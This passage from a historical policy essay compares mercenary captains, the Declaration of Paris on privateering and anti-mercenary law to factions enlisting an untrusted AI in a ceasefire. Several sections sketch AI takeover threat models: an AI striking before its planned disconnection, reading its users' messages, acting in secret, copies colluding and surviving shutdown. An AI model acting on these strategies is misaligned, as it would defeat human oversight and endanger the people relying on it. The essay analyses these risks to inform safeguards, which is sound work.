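| 1380–94 | Chiefly Florence | Milan, in the last big war |

Not all these changes were betrayals. When Florence bribed most of Hawkwood's company to desert Pisa in 1364, he stayed with the few who remained. After losing a battle, he helped a Pisan merchant, Giovanni dell'Agnello, make himself ruler of the city that had hired them both.

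In 1375 the pope made a truce with Milan and no longer needed such a large army. Hawkwood led it towards Tuscany, where Florence paid him 130,000 florins to promise not to attack for five years. Pisa and Siena paid about 30,000 each, and Lucca and Arezzo paid less. Hawkwood had reason enough of his own to go, but many Florentines believed that the pope had sent him, and their suspicion helped to start a war between Florence and the papacy that autumn. Hawkwood had acted as Schelling's "catalytic" third party, which provokes a war between two others, and he had not needed to forge anything to do it.

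The money bought Florence some protection, as Hawkwood stayed in papal service when the war began but largely spared Florentine territory. But at Cesena in February 1377, on a papal legate's orders, his men took part in a massacre that killed several thousand people. A few months later he joined Florence and Milan against the pope and married an illegitimate daughter of Milan's ruler. Florence eventually kept him with pensions, property and citizenship, and he defended it against Milan in the early 1390s. He died there in 1394 and received a state funeral.

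Siena, a weaker city in the same market, spent 291,379 florins buying off mercenary companies between 1342 and 1399, or about 5,000 a year on average. Each payment kept a company fed and together until its next visit. It also made the company more likely to go next to a neighbour, so a payment that was sensible for one city made the region worse off.

### Why the leagues broke down

The cities understood this and formed leagues against the companies. *City Leagues, Mercenary Companies, and Regional Recruitment in Late Medieval Tuscany* (2022) traces these leagues, called *taglie*, from 1347 to 1396. The leagues often failed in battle or collapsed after a few months.

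In 1359 Florence refused to pay the Great Company, a band of mainly German soldiers under Konrad von Landau, and raised an army with help from several lords, including Bernabò Visconti of Milan. The company withdrew without a major battle. But an alliance like this had to hold together long enough to convince the company that nobody would pay, and any member could undermine it by making a separate deal with the company.

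Some invented figures show how fragile that was. Suppose three cities can destroy a company if each spends 20,000 florins, and a city without protection pays a ransom of 15,000 a year. If one member makes a separate deal, the campaign fails and the others have to pay the ransom as well as the cost of their troops. A city that looks only one year ahead never joins, because the campaign costs more than the ransom. A city that expects three years of demands should join if the chance that both partners will hold firm is above 44 per cent, so each must be about 67 per cent reliable. A bigger league can share the cost but has more members who might settle. If six cities divide the same 60,000 florins, each of a city's five partners must be about 74 per cent reliable.

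The members also fought one another. Florence and Pisa were at war within five years of the success of 1359, and both hired foreigners. A league, like any single city, needed cavalry, and it hired much of its cavalry from the same pool of mercenaries it was trying to suppress. Dismissing these soldiers after the campaign would have put more unemployed men on the roads.

From 1357 onwards, popes several times offered crusading indulgences, which promised remission of the penalties for sin, to those who fought the companies (Housley, 2016, *The Mercenary Companies, the Papacy, and the Crusades, 1356–1378*). Urban V also excommunicated the companies and people who dealt with them, and in 1366 he brought Florence, Siena, Pisa and others into a league. Yet a ruler could sincerely want the companies gone and still need to hire one. Urban's successor, Gregory XI, hired Hawkwood in 1372, and Bernabò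 Visconti, another of Hawkwood's employers, proposed an Italian league against the companies in 1380.

Historians disagree about what the failures mean. Earlier scholars blamed the failures on military rivalry and a growing culture of deception. *City Leagues* describes the *taglie* as corporate associations that also coordinated money, kept social order and expressed a shared belief in urban independence. These wider purposes help explain why cities kept founding leagues for half a century after so many had failed. The leagues were still a weak means of restraint, because they had no permanent force of their own and a member that broke its word suffered little except its neighbours' anger.

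The free companies disappeared mostly because their captains could find steady work. Around 1400 the larger states had absorbed many of their neighbours and could offer such work, so fewer captains had to live by plunder. The states kept hiring mercenaries and became better at it, though two fifteenth-century captains show how much could still go wrong.

### Carmagnola and Sforza

Francesco Bussone, known as Carmagnola, won back much of the duchy of Milan for Filippo Maria Visconti, then quarrelled with him and went over to Venice in 1425. He helped the Venetians take Brescia and beat the Milanese at Maclodio in 1427. After that he released prisoners, found reasons not to advance and exchanged messages with Visconti. In 1431 he failed to help a Venetian fleet when the Milanese destroyed it nearby on the river Po.

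Venice could not prove that he meant to change sides, and dismissing him might have sent him back to Milan. In the spring of 1432 the Council of Ten, which dealt with state security, invited him to the city to discuss the coming campaign. His hosts received him with honour until he reached the doge's palace, where guards arrested him. The council had him tortured, convicted him of treason and had him beheaded on 5 May. Historians disagree over whether he was a traitor or only a cautious general with poor political sense.

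Milan had no such success with Francesco Sforza. Sforza, the son of a mercenary captain, had fought both for and against Duke Filippo Maria Visconti and had married his daughter. When the duke died in 1447 without a legitimate heir, the citizens proclaimed a republic. They were at war with Venice and needed a general, so they hired Sforza, although they knew he hoped to inherit the duchy. In September 1448 he defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio. In October he agreed to give them territory in return for their help in taking Milan.

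The Venetians came to fear Sforza's growing power and made peace with the republic in 1449, but he no longer needed them. He blockaded Milan until its hungry people rose against their government, and he entered the city in February 1450 as its lord. Both sides had paid for his army within three years, each meaning to use him against the other, and he took what they were fighting over. This is about as close as history comes to the version of P in which both factions arm the same third party.

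Venice had advantages the Milanese republic lacked. Its civilian commissioners travelled with the army and reported on Carmagnola, its treasury could pay the troops without him, and it had other captains to replace him. The Milanese republic was new, divided and short of money. By the time it had good evidence against Sforza, it had no other army that could stop him.

### Was Machiavelli right?

Niccolò Machiavelli argued in chapters 12 and 13 of *The Prince*, written around 1513 after two decades of foreign invasions, that a ruler who relies on mercenaries will never be secure. An incompetent captain will lose the ruler's wars, and a capable one will want power for himself. He thought Venice had killed Carmagnola because it expected no more victories from him and was afraid to let him go. Hawkwood never won a complete victory, so Machiavelli thought nobody could know whether he was loyal,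 but if he had won one, Florence would have been at his mercy. If a helper has never had the chance to take over, its good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do with one. METR's reviewers faced the same difficulty when they found that Anthropic's models seemed safe mainly because their capabilities were limited.

The historian Michael Mallett disputed this picture in *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974). He found that fifteenth-century states gained a good deal of control over their captains. Contracts lengthened from a few months to a year or more, and states paid retainers in peacetime, granted captains land and kept standing forces. Bartolomeo Colleoni, who had changed sides several times as a younger man, commanded Venice's army for some twenty years until his death in 1475. Venice also hired many soldiers directly, often men whose captain had died or left. The loyalty of these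 *lanze spezzate*, or "broken lances", no longer depended on a captain's. William Caferro similarly found in Florentine pay records that some foreign cavalrymen in the fourteenth century served the city year after year, although their written contracts were short.

Machiavelli also exaggerated how much condottieri colluded. He accused them of sparing one another, and in his history of Florence he wrote that only one man died at the battle of Anghiari in 1440. Mallett puts the dead at about 900. Some did collude, though. At Canturino in 1363, the Hungarians in the Great Company refused to fight their countrymen in Hawkwood's company and left the field, which contributed to their employer's defeat. Copies of a single AI in two armies would have more in common than those Hungarians did.

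Machiavelli's remedy was a citizen militia, which he organised for Florence from 1505. It helped to recover Pisa in 1509 but collapsed against Spanish infantry at Prato in 1512. Mallett has the stronger argument overall about Venice, a rich state with patient institutions, but his evidence supports a narrower conclusion about the officers in the ceasefire case. The Venetian methods worked over years, because a captain's small failures at a muster or a siege gave his employers warning. They also required an employer that could outbid its rivals and replace the captain. A province that is losing a war doesn't have years to watch for such failures or a second AI to switch to.

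In chapter 13 Machiavelli judged "auxiliaries", troops borrowed from another ruler, to be even more dangerous than mercenaries. Mercenaries need time to organise a takeover, because the state that hired them also pays them and they have no single loyalty, whereas auxiliaries arrive united and already obey somebody else. An AI whose copies all pursue the same aims is more like auxiliaries than like a band of men who joined for loot.

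### How states stopped hiring

Foreign soldiers remained common in European armies for another three centuries. According to the political scientist Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), foreigners made up about half of the Prussian army in 1786 and more than a fifth of the French army in 1789. Britain hired about 30,000 Germans to fight the American revolutionaries. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the practice had nearly disappeared among the main powers, though no treaty had banned it.

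The first important laws restricted the supply of soldiers. In 1793 the French envoy to the United States, Edmond-Charles Genêt, recruited Americans and fitted out privateers in American ports, which risked drawing the neutral country into war with Britain. The Neutrality Act of 1794 made it a crime, on American soil, to enlist for a foreign state or to launch a military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. Britain passed a Foreign Enlistment Act in 1819, when its veterans were leaving to fight for independence in Spanish America, but many went anyway. Switzerland, once a major supplier of soldiers, banned new contracts to provide troops to foreign states in its 1848 constitution. A 1907 Hague convention bars belligerents from forming combat units or opening recruiting offices on neutral territory, but it does not hold a neutral state responsible for individuals who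 cross the border to enlist.

These laws could have real consequences. During the Crimean War, Britain decided in 1854 to raise foreign legions and looked for recruits in the United States, among other places. The United States government expelled the British minister in 1856 for his part in the recruiting. The legions enrolled thousands of men but never fought, and Thomson treats the episode as the last time a state tried to buy an army of foreigners.

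Meanwhile, states found a substitute for mercenaries in their own people. Revolutionary France decreed mass conscription in 1793 and soon had more soldiers than any ruler could have hired. After Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806, Prussia dismissed its foreign troops and began to build an army of its own subjects.

There are three competing explanations for the change. Thomson attributes it to relations between states. Once governments claimed authority over their subjects' violence, other governments held them responsible for it, and a state that wished to stay neutral had to stop its people from fighting abroad. Deborah Avant argues in *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) that this leaves out domestic politics. Enlightenment ideas had made a citizen army thinkable, but reformers prevailed where a defeat had discredited the old system and the ruling coalition was open to change, as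 in Prussia. Other states then copied the armies that won. Britain had suffered no such defeat on land and kept its old system longer. In *Mercenaries* (2007), Sarah Percy gives more weight to morality. She traces a norm against mercenaries back to the Middle Ages, based on the objections that they fight outside legitimate control and that they kill for money instead of a cause.

The medieval evidence suggests that moral disapproval alone was not enough to stop rulers from hiring mercenaries. Pope Urban V called the mercenary companies "a multitude of villains" (quoted in Caferro), but his successor hired one. Thomson's account fits the foreign-enlistment laws well, since they mostly stopped a state's own people from serving abroad and left the government free to hire foreigners. But it doesn't explain why governments wanted fewer foreigners in their own armies, and Avant's account is strongest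 on that question. The norm Percy describes may explain why hiring mercenaries stayed disreputable after armies had changed and hired soldiers had become useful again.

None of these accounts describes states giving up mercenaries through a bargain in which each abstained as long as the others did. A state that stopped hiring in 1815 was in little danger from a neighbour that continued, because conscripts were cheaper and more numerous, so T had become very small. For two factions, the equivalent of conscripts would be an AI that they understood well and that could do most of what the untrusted one offered. Having such an AI might do more to keep them from enlisting the untrusted one than any promise to each other.

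### A ban with six conditions

Treaties against mercenaries came later and had a different purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, small groups of white mercenaries fought in the Congo, Biafra and Angola, and in January 1977 one group flew into Benin and tried to overthrow its government. Newly independent African states wanted a ban. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted later that year, denies mercenaries the right to be treated as lawful combatants or prisoners of war, but it does not forbid states to hire them. It also applies only to people who meet all six conditions in its definition of a mercenary.

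| Condition | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone recruited the person specially to fight in an armed conflict | Guards and trainers on general contracts |
| The person takes a direct part in the fighting | Planners, mechanics and instructors |
| The main motive is private gain, and the promised pay is well above that of comparable regular soldiers | Anyone who can claim a cause, or who earns ordinary pay |
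| The person is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory it controls | Americans guarding convoys in occupied Iraq; Russians fighting in Ukraine |
| The person does not belong to a party's armed forces | Foreigners whom an army has formally enrolled |
| No state outside the conflict sent the person on official duty as a member of its armed forces | Foreign military advisers |

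A long list of conditions is hard to satisfy even when each one seems reasonable. The historian Geoffrey Best joked that any mercenary who could not escape the definition deserved to be shot, along with his lawyer. If a prosecutor had a 90 per cent chance of proving each of the six conditions, and the chances were independent, the case would succeed only 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it would succeed 26 per cent of the time.

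The United Nations' *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* (1989) goes further, because its parties promise not to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries themselves. Its definition also covers people hired to overthrow a government outside an ordinary war, and no longer requires direct participation. Most of the other conditions remain, and a person must still meet all of them to count as a mercenary. Cuba objected to this when it joined in 2007, declaring that payment of any amount should be enough and that a person need not meet every criterion.

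The convention took almost twelve years to come into force. By November 2025 it had 38 parties, according to the French edition of the United Nations' status list, *Convention internationale contre le recrutement, l'utilisation, le financement et l'instruction de mercenaires*. The most recent, Côte d'Ivoire, joined that January. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council is on the list. Germany, Poland and Angola signed in 1990 but never ratified. According to the legal scholar Sorcha MacLeod on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Colombia approved accession in March 2026 and will become the 39th party once it deposits the documents.

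Colombia's reasons are practical. Its long internal war left many trained soldiers with small pensions, and foreign recruiters have sought them out. In March a UN working group spent 12 days in the country studying the problem, according to RUSI, a British defence institute whose researcher Joana de Deus Pereira took part. The new law will be hard to enforce. Colombia has about 1,300 private security companies with over 400,000 employees, and the working group found that the agency that oversees them lacked money and staff and was absent from remote areas, according to MercoPress (2026). The United States, which is not a party to the convention, has instead used financial sanctions, which don't require anyone to prove six conditions in court. On 17 April 2026 it sanctioned five people and organisations linked to the recruitment of former Colombian soldiers for a paramilitary force in Sudan's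 civil war, as Manojkumar (2026) describes in *Colombian Mercenaries, U.S. Sanctions, and the Sudan Crisis*.

Private military companies have grown up outside the definition of a mercenary. Executive Outcomes, a South African firm, fought rebels for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s, and the United States employed tens of thousands of armed contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008, 17 governments agreed the non-binding Montreux Document, which sets out good practice for dealing with such companies. Dozens more have since endorsed it. By 2008, many governments had moved from banning hired fighters to regulating them.

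Percy thinks that states disliked mercenaries despite the weak law against them. In her view, they disagreed about how far a state should answer for its citizens abroad, and they defined mercenaries by motive because that was what they objected to. Motive is very hard to prove. MacLeod notes that only a few mercenaries who have fought in Ukraine since 2014 have been prosecuted. An AI pledge that applied only to "misaligned" systems would have a similar problem of proof.

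The bans have made hiring mercenaries embarrassing without ending it, which gives governments a reason to hide it. The Russian government spent years denying any connection with the Wagner Group, its most useful private army. A pledge that leads factions to hide enlistment likewise makes it harder for rivals to know when to respond.

### What Wagner's mutiny adds

Wagner, owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with close ties to the Kremlin, appeared in 2014 during Russia's first war in Ukraine. It later fought in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali. Being a mercenary was a crime under Russian law throughout. Mali's military rulers brought Wagner in even though the country had been a party to the UN convention since 2002. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wagner recruited tens of thousands of convicts and led the assault on the city of Bakhmut. Vladimir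 Putin later said the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023.

Prigozhin quarrelled openly with Russia's military leaders over ammunition and credit. On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his control of his men. On 24 June they took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and an armoured column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. That evening Prigozhin accepted a settlement arranged by the president of Belarus and turned back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

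No rival had bid for Wagner's services, so competition cannot explain the mutiny. The deadline is a better explanation, because Prigozhin had an army that month and would not have had one the next. Fearon argues that this kind of shift in power makes a party fight before it weakens. Venice avoided the problem by hiding its intentions from Carmagnola until he was in the palace. The officers in the ceasefire case may tell themselves that they will disconnect the AI when the war ends, but if the AI expects this, its best time to act is before then, while they still depend on it. They would also find it hard to hide the plan from an adviser that reads their messages.

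Russia continued Wagner's work after the mutiny, but replaced much of Wagner in Africa with a force called Africa Corps, whose personnel are "directly contracted by the Russian state", as the UK government put it in *UN Human Rights Council 60*. Venice had done much the same with its broken lances. Belarus, a party to the convention since 1997, took in some of Wagner's fighters and had them train its soldiers.

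### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mercenaries could do only limited harm because they were human. Hawkwood wanted money, land and a respectable old age, and Florence could give him all three without giving up the city. The AI in the opening case wants a guarded building and electricity, and supplying them makes it more capable of whatever it plans to do next. Hawkwood also grew old. Even Sforza needed living subjects to pay his taxes, whereas an AI that could run its own factories would not need the people it had defeated. Sforza ruled Milan for sixteen years in a fairly ordinary way. The Milanese lost their republic, a far smaller loss than the catastrophe that *q* measures.

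Mercenaries were also few in number. A large company had some thousands of men, who took years to train and could not be copied. A company could split, as Hawkwood's did when Florence bribed most of his men to leave, and companies fought one another for pay. Copies of one AI might have no quarrel with one another that a bribe could exploit.

An AI may be easier to judge than a mercenary because it can be put through the same situation again. Nobody could return Carmagnola to the bank of the Po to see whether he would abandon the fleet a second time. Anthropic did something like this with its own model, re-running it with altered evidence. The officers can't do the same with only a letter, because the test requires possession of the model and time to study it.

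The comparison between mercenaries and AI is weakest when it comes to killing them. Landau died of his wounds after Canturino, and his company never recovered its old strength. Carmagnola's command ended when Venice beheaded him. But a government that destroys every machine in a seized data center may still not know whether the AI is running somewhere else.

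## How did states give up privateering, and did the ban hold?

States gave up privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, by treaty, whereas they stopped hiring foreign soldiers mostly without promising one another anything. Seven powers made the promise on privateers in 1856, and dozens of other states joined them. No country at war has relied seriously on privateers since the American Civil War, but the treaty was only one reason for that.

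### War at private expense

A privateer was a ship owned by private investors. They applied to their government for a letter of marque, which allowed them to capture enemy ships, and usually deposited a bond against misconduct. The crew took a captured ship to port, where a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful. If it was, the owners sold the ship and its cargo at auction and shared the money with the crew. The government paid no wages and lost little if the privateer sank.

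This suited a country with many merchant ships and few warships. In the War of 1812, about 500 American privateers took well over 1,000 British merchant ships, and the Royal Navy had to spare warships to guard convoys. But a privateer spent months beyond its government's reach, and its crew earned nothing by letting a doubtful ship go, so neutral traders often suffered.

A weak naval power could also look abroad for privateers. In February 1854, as Britain and France prepared to fight Russia in the Crimean War, they learned that the tsar was seeking American consent to issue Russian letters of marque to United States citizens. Piggott (1919) describes this in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, using British diplomatic papers. Nothing came of the plan, but it resembles the offer in the ceasefire case because in both the weaker side looks for outside help that its enemy would find hard to stop.

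### Four points in one package

Britain and France announced that they did not intend to commission privateers in that war and would leave most neutral trade alone. At the peace congress two years later, they and five other powers made these rules permanent in the Declaration of Paris of 16 April 1856. The table paraphrases the four points in the ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. Contraband means goods useful for war.

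| Point | Main effect |
|---|---|
| No more privateering | Parties could no longer license private ships against one another |
| A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband | Britain gave up seizing enemy cargo on neutral ships |
| Neutral goods are safe on enemy ships, except contraband | France gave up seizing neutral cargo on enemy ships |
| A blockade counts only if enough ships are there to enforce it | Nobody could close a coast by proclamation alone |

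The second point surprised people, because Britain had defended the old practice against most of Europe for generations. In *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013), the historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer explains it as a package deal in which Britain accepted wider neutral rights in return for a ban on privateers, who were central to American plans for any war with Britain. His book, *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014), presents the Declaration as an aggressive and successful British move.

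Piggott thought Britain had given up both practices for nothing, because the Americans never signed. But after writing his main text, he found a memorandum that supports Lemnitzer's account of what Britain wanted. The United States had offered Portugal a treaty protecting neutral trade, and Portugal asked Lord Clarendon, the British foreign secretary, for advice. Clarendon recommended accepting only if the Americans gave up letters of marque, which he thought suited their "adventurous spirit and buccaneering habits".

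Tying the four points together put pressure on the Americans. At their last session, the powers agreed that no party could make a new agreement on neutral rights in wartime unless it rested on all four. The United States had been signing treaties on the second and third points alone. Russia, Peru and the Two Sicilies had already agreed to them, and Piggott says France was about to. Russia made sure that existing treaties survived, but a state that joined the Declaration could no longer accept the American offer unless the treaty also banned privateering.

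Other states could join later, which was new in treaty-making. The rules applied only between parties, so a state that joined gave up nothing in a war against one that had not. Even landlocked Baden joined. The usual total is 55 parties, including free cities and small German states that no longer exist, although lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* gives 65. Spain and Mexico at first accepted every point except the ban on privateers.

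Piggott found the rules confused when only some states belonged to the treaty. If Britain was at war with a state outside the treaty and a neutral member carried that enemy's goods, the neutral could claim the protection of its flag, but the enemy had no right to benefit from a treaty it had refused to sign. Piggott thought Britain could still seize the goods, which would have left the neutral with less protection than it expected.

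People also disagreed about whether the promise survived the outbreak of war. Sir George Cornewall Lewis, Britain's war secretary, told the House of Commons in 1862 that the Declaration would stop binding Britain towards a party it was fighting. His critics replied that a treaty about conduct in war has to apply in war. They had the better argument, at least about privateers, because governments license them only against enemies. Two factions that sign a pledge during a ceasefire would be wise to say in it that it still applies if the ceasefire fails.

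### The American counter-offer

William Marcy, the American secretary of state, refused to join the ban in July 1856. He compared privateers to the volunteers who would strengthen the small American army in wartime, and said that large permanent forces were expensive and dangerous to liberty. He also argued that the ban would increase the advantage of strong navies. A country with a much larger navy than its enemy could contain the enemy's warships with half of its own, or fewer, and use the rest to destroy the enemy's trade. Without privateers, the weaker country would have few ways to retaliate.

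Marcy offered to accept all four points if the powers added a sentence, known as the Marcy amendment, that would also protect private property at sea from enemy warships, except for contraband. To see why two countries could disagree about this even if both wanted to protect their merchants, suppose each has 100 merchant ships at sea. The country with the stronger navy can capture 60 of the other's ships with its warships and another 10 with privateers. The country with the weaker navy can capture 10 with its warships and another 40 with privateers.

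| Rule | Stronger navy's country loses | Weaker navy's country loses |
|---|---|---|
| Privateers allowed | 50 | 70 |
| Declaration of Paris | 10 | 60 |
| Marcy amendment | 0 | 0 |

Both countries lose the fewest ships under Marcy's rule. But a government that hopes to win by ruining its enemy's trade will prefer the Declaration, under which it loses 10 ships and the enemy loses 60. The weaker country saves 10 ships by accepting the Declaration but gives up most of its power to retaliate, so it has a practical reason to refuse.

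Merchants in the port city of Bremen took up the American idea, and the campaign nearly isolated Britain, according to Hattendorf (2015) in *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, a review of Lemnitzer's book. A new American administration suspended the talks in April 1857, but Lemnitzer (2014) notes that the amendment remained official policy until the Hague conference of 1907. When the Americans raised it again in 1861, the British foreign secretary, Lord John Russell, objected that it would weaken every state with both a navy and merchant ships. He added that nobody could reliably tell an honest merchant ship from one secretly fitted out for war.

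Marcy had raised a similar problem about privateers. Every government decides which ships belong to its navy, so it was unclear who would judge whether a particular ship was a privateer or a warship. He feared that the strongest navies would decide for themselves and enforce their decisions.

He also knew of only two earlier treaties against privateering. Sweden and the Dutch Republic made one in 1675, but they were soon at war and ignored it. The United States and Prussia made another in 1785 but dropped the promise when they renewed the treaty in 1799. A state that broke a two-party promise offended an enemy it was already fighting, while one that broke the Declaration could also offend neutral states whose ports and trade it needed.

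### Confederate privateers

Lemnitzer points out in *The Declaration of Paris and the American Civil War* that the first major war under the Declaration's rules was between two sides that had not signed it. In April 1861 the Confederacy, which had almost no navy, invited shipowners to apply for letters of marque. The Union had defended privateering five years earlier, but now it had a large merchant fleet to protect and wanted to join the ban.

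Britain and France were willing to let the Union join, but distrusted its motives. The Union regarded the Confederates as rebels with no right to issue licences. If it signed for the whole country, it could demand that the European powers treat Southern privateers as pirates. According to the British ambassador in Paris, the American minister there hardly concealed this aim. In July the Union offered to sign the four points without Marcy's amendment. Russell agreed, but in August he proposed adding a statement that Britain was taking on no obligation concerning America's "internal differences". The American minister in London refused to sign on those terms, and the talks ended.

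Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, wrote in June that if the Union had joined the ban as soon as the Confederacy announced its plan, Britain and France might have persuaded the Confederates not to issue the licences. By then the privateers were at sea and taking ships. The promise had seemed public-spirited in 1856, but once one side stood to gain from it, it looked like a way to hurt the other. An AI pledge that factions propose only after a rival has enlisted an AI would meet the same suspicion.

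Britain and France also approached the Confederates, but did not ask them to give up privateering. In August they accepted the other three points and kept the right to use privateers. The British consul who handled the approach reported that the Confederates relied on privateers most to hurt the enemy's trade. He obtained their instructions to privateers, which ordered them to respect neutral ships and bring captures before a court.

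The closing of neutral ports did more to stop the privateers than these talks did. Britain, France and other states soon refused to let either side bring captured ships into their harbours, so the Confederates could use only their own ports, which were behind a tightening Union blockade. The privateer *Jefferson Davis* took nine ships in less than two months but got only two into Southern ports. As an illustration, if each ship sold for $20,000 and the voyage cost $60,000, selling seven would make a profit of $80,000, while selling two would lose $20,000.

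The Union had less success with punishment. It tried the crew of another privateer, the *Savannah*, for piracy, a capital crime. The Confederacy chose Union prisoners to execute if the crew were put to death, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. The Union then dropped the charges and treated captured crews as prisoners of war. Privateering faded anyway after the first year, as investors saw how little they could earn.

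### Private ships under naval command

Prussia tested the limits of the ban in 1870, during its war with France, whose navy was far stronger. On 24 July it decreed a volunteer naval force, for which private owners would provide ships and find crews. The crews would serve under naval discipline for the rest of the war. Lemnitzer's *'Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration'* (2014) gives the bounty for sinking an enemy ship as 15,000 to 50,000 thalers, depending on its size. France called this privateering under another name. British government lawyers disagreed, because the crews would answer to the Prussian navy. No ship of the force ever went to sea.

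Prussia began that war by applying Marcy's principle and leaving French merchant ships alone, much as the belligerents had done in Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. The French navy nevertheless attacked German trade around the world and imposed a blockade that the Germans considered unlawful. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, concluded that French violations entitled Prussia to attack French trade without restriction. The quarrel went far enough that the title of Lemnitzer's chapter quotes the idea of withdrawing from the Declaration.

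Neither Spain nor the United States was a party to the ban when they went to war in 1898, so both could have issued letters of marque. The United States announced that it would not. Spain expressly kept the right but did not use it, and instead organised merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers under naval law. The American navy also bought or borrowed private steamers, including four fast passenger liners. A Spanish artillery captain who observed the war thought this was plainly privateering.

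These decisions suggest that the rule had gained influence beyond the treaty, since President McKinley justified his decision by "the present views of nations". But the United States gave up little, because it now had a much better navy than Spain and needed private raiders far less than in Marcy's day. It would have been a harder test of the rule if a side without a navy had renounced them.

The Hague conference of 1907 adopted a convention that answered Marcy's question about which ships counted as warships. A merchant ship converted for war had to be under the direct control of its government and carry the outward marks of a warship. Its commander had to hold a naval commission and appear on the official list of officers, and its crew had to be under military discipline. The ship had to obey the laws of war, and its government had to announce the conversion promptly. The naval historian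 Michael Crawford says the convention was meant to reaffirm the abolition of privateering. The United States declined to join the convention, as it had declined to join the Declaration, but Spain and Mexico soon acceded to the Declaration.

This approach avoids a weakness of the mercenary ban. A fighter escapes the legal definition of a mercenary by failing to meet any one of its six conditions. Under the Hague convention, a ship must meet all six conditions to count as a lawful warship, so missing one counts against a disguised privateer. If it had a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, as in the mercenary example, it would pass only 53 per cent of the time. A pledge between factions could likewise list the conditions an AI must meet before they may use it, which would be easier than defining every AI they must refuse.

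### Why privateers disappeared

Lemnitzer attributes the end of privateering mainly to great-power pressure. In his account, the Declaration ended the practice by closing most of the world's ports to privateers. The Confederate case fits this account well, but the Declaration's text contains no provision on ports. Sweden and Denmark had also announced in January 1854, before the Declaration, that they would not admit privateers. The treaty probably made such refusals easier to justify and more common, without being their only cause.

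Janice Thomson's account of mercenaries stresses governments' responsibility for their subjects' violence. This broader explanation also fits part of the evidence on privateering. In 1861 Russell warned that Britain would hold any government that issued letters of marque liable for its privateers' wrongful acts. Prussia, Spain and the United States all later used or planned to use private ships, but put them under naval command. Thomson's explanation accounts for the form of the change better than for its date or the American refusal.

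Modest raiders still had plenty to catch in 1856, because most merchant vessels were sailing ships, according to Lemnitzer (2014) in *'Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us'*. Many writers have nonetheless treated privateers as obsolete by then, because steam engines and heavier guns made warships too expensive to imitate. The Confederate navy's cruiser *Alabama* captured about 65 ships and burned most of them. That suited a government that wanted the enemy's trade destroyed, but a privateer's investors needed captures they could sell.

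Attacking trade was still useful in the 1860s, but it was no longer profitable for private investors, largely because of port closures. Few governments tried to restore the profits because state navies had grown. By 1898 the Spanish admiral Pascual Cervera thought that modern ships had made privateering almost impossible. He seems to have exaggerated, since the American liners in the same war showed that civilians could still run useful ships if the navy paid for them.

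### Did submarines make the ban pointless?

In the First World War, German submarines sank about 5,000 merchant ships, far more than American privateers had taken in the War of 1812. Hattendorf connects this campaign with 1870, because Germany again argued that its enemy's violations entitled it to attack trade without limits. The submarines did not break the ban on privateering, because they belonged to the state and had naval officers and disciplined crews. But if the ban was meant to protect merchants, it failed within sixty years.

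The neutral rights that Britain had accepted in exchange for the ban did not hold in the First World War either. The Spectator (1919) remarked that if Britain had faithfully followed the second point during the war, it would still have been fighting a vigorous Germany. Each side in that war cited the other's conduct to excuse its own. Although the bargain that had helped to abolish privateers had broken down, they did not return, because neither side needed them any more.

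This is a weaker objection to an AI pledge if the pledge is meant to stop factions from strengthening an AI that may turn on both of them. A submarine could do a privateer's work without giving private investors a fleet. Similarly, a weaker AI that its users understand and control might do some of an untrusted AI's work, and the pledge would then have achieved its purpose even if the war became no gentler. The comparison holds only if the users really do control the weaker AI. A naval commission and the threat of court martial gave a government some hold over a submarine's captain, but an AI may still pursue aims that nobody gave it after its own company has put it through every formal approval.

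### What an AI pledge could borrow

Other states could get something they wanted only by accepting the ban as well. Factions might similarly offer trade, aid or a share of computing power only to those that pledge not to use an AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Washington makes an offer of this kind, but more than a dozen countries refuse it. Their position resembles Marcy's, because a pledge to abstain is hardest on the side that expects to lose without an AI, just as the ban on privateers was hardest on the country with the weaker navy.

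A pledge not to enlist AI would be dangerous if, like the Declaration, it applied only between its parties. That limit made the Declaration safe to join, because a privateer that Britain licensed against an outsider was no threat to France. But an AI that a government enlists against an outsider may later turn on every party to the pledge. Members would therefore need to promise not to enlist one against anybody, which would leave them more exposed to rivals outside the agreement and make the promise harder to obtain.

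Privateers also operated openly. A crew carried its letter of marque because it could save them from hanging as pirates, and the owners needed a public court and an auction to make money. An enlisted AI has no such reason to reveal itself. It might help a command read the enemy's messages for months, and every week of secrecy would make its help more valuable.

Neutral states could still try to deny an untrusted AI the resources it needs, as they closed their ports to captured ships. They could refuse to sell advanced chips or rent computing power to a government that hosts one. That might work against a poor province with no data centre of its own. A government that already has the building, chips and electricity would depend less on neutral states, much as the Confederacy would have if its own harbours had been open. The war might also be over before its neighbours learned what was running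 there.

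## Why was poison gas mostly withheld in the Second World War?

The first promise not to use poison gas failed in the First World War. At the Hague conference of 1899, governments agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Like the Declaration of Paris, the agreement applied only between its parties, and it lapsed once a non-party joined either side in a war. All the major powers except the United States and Japan ratified it, according to NDU Press (2020). No army had such shells yet, and Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, note that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much.

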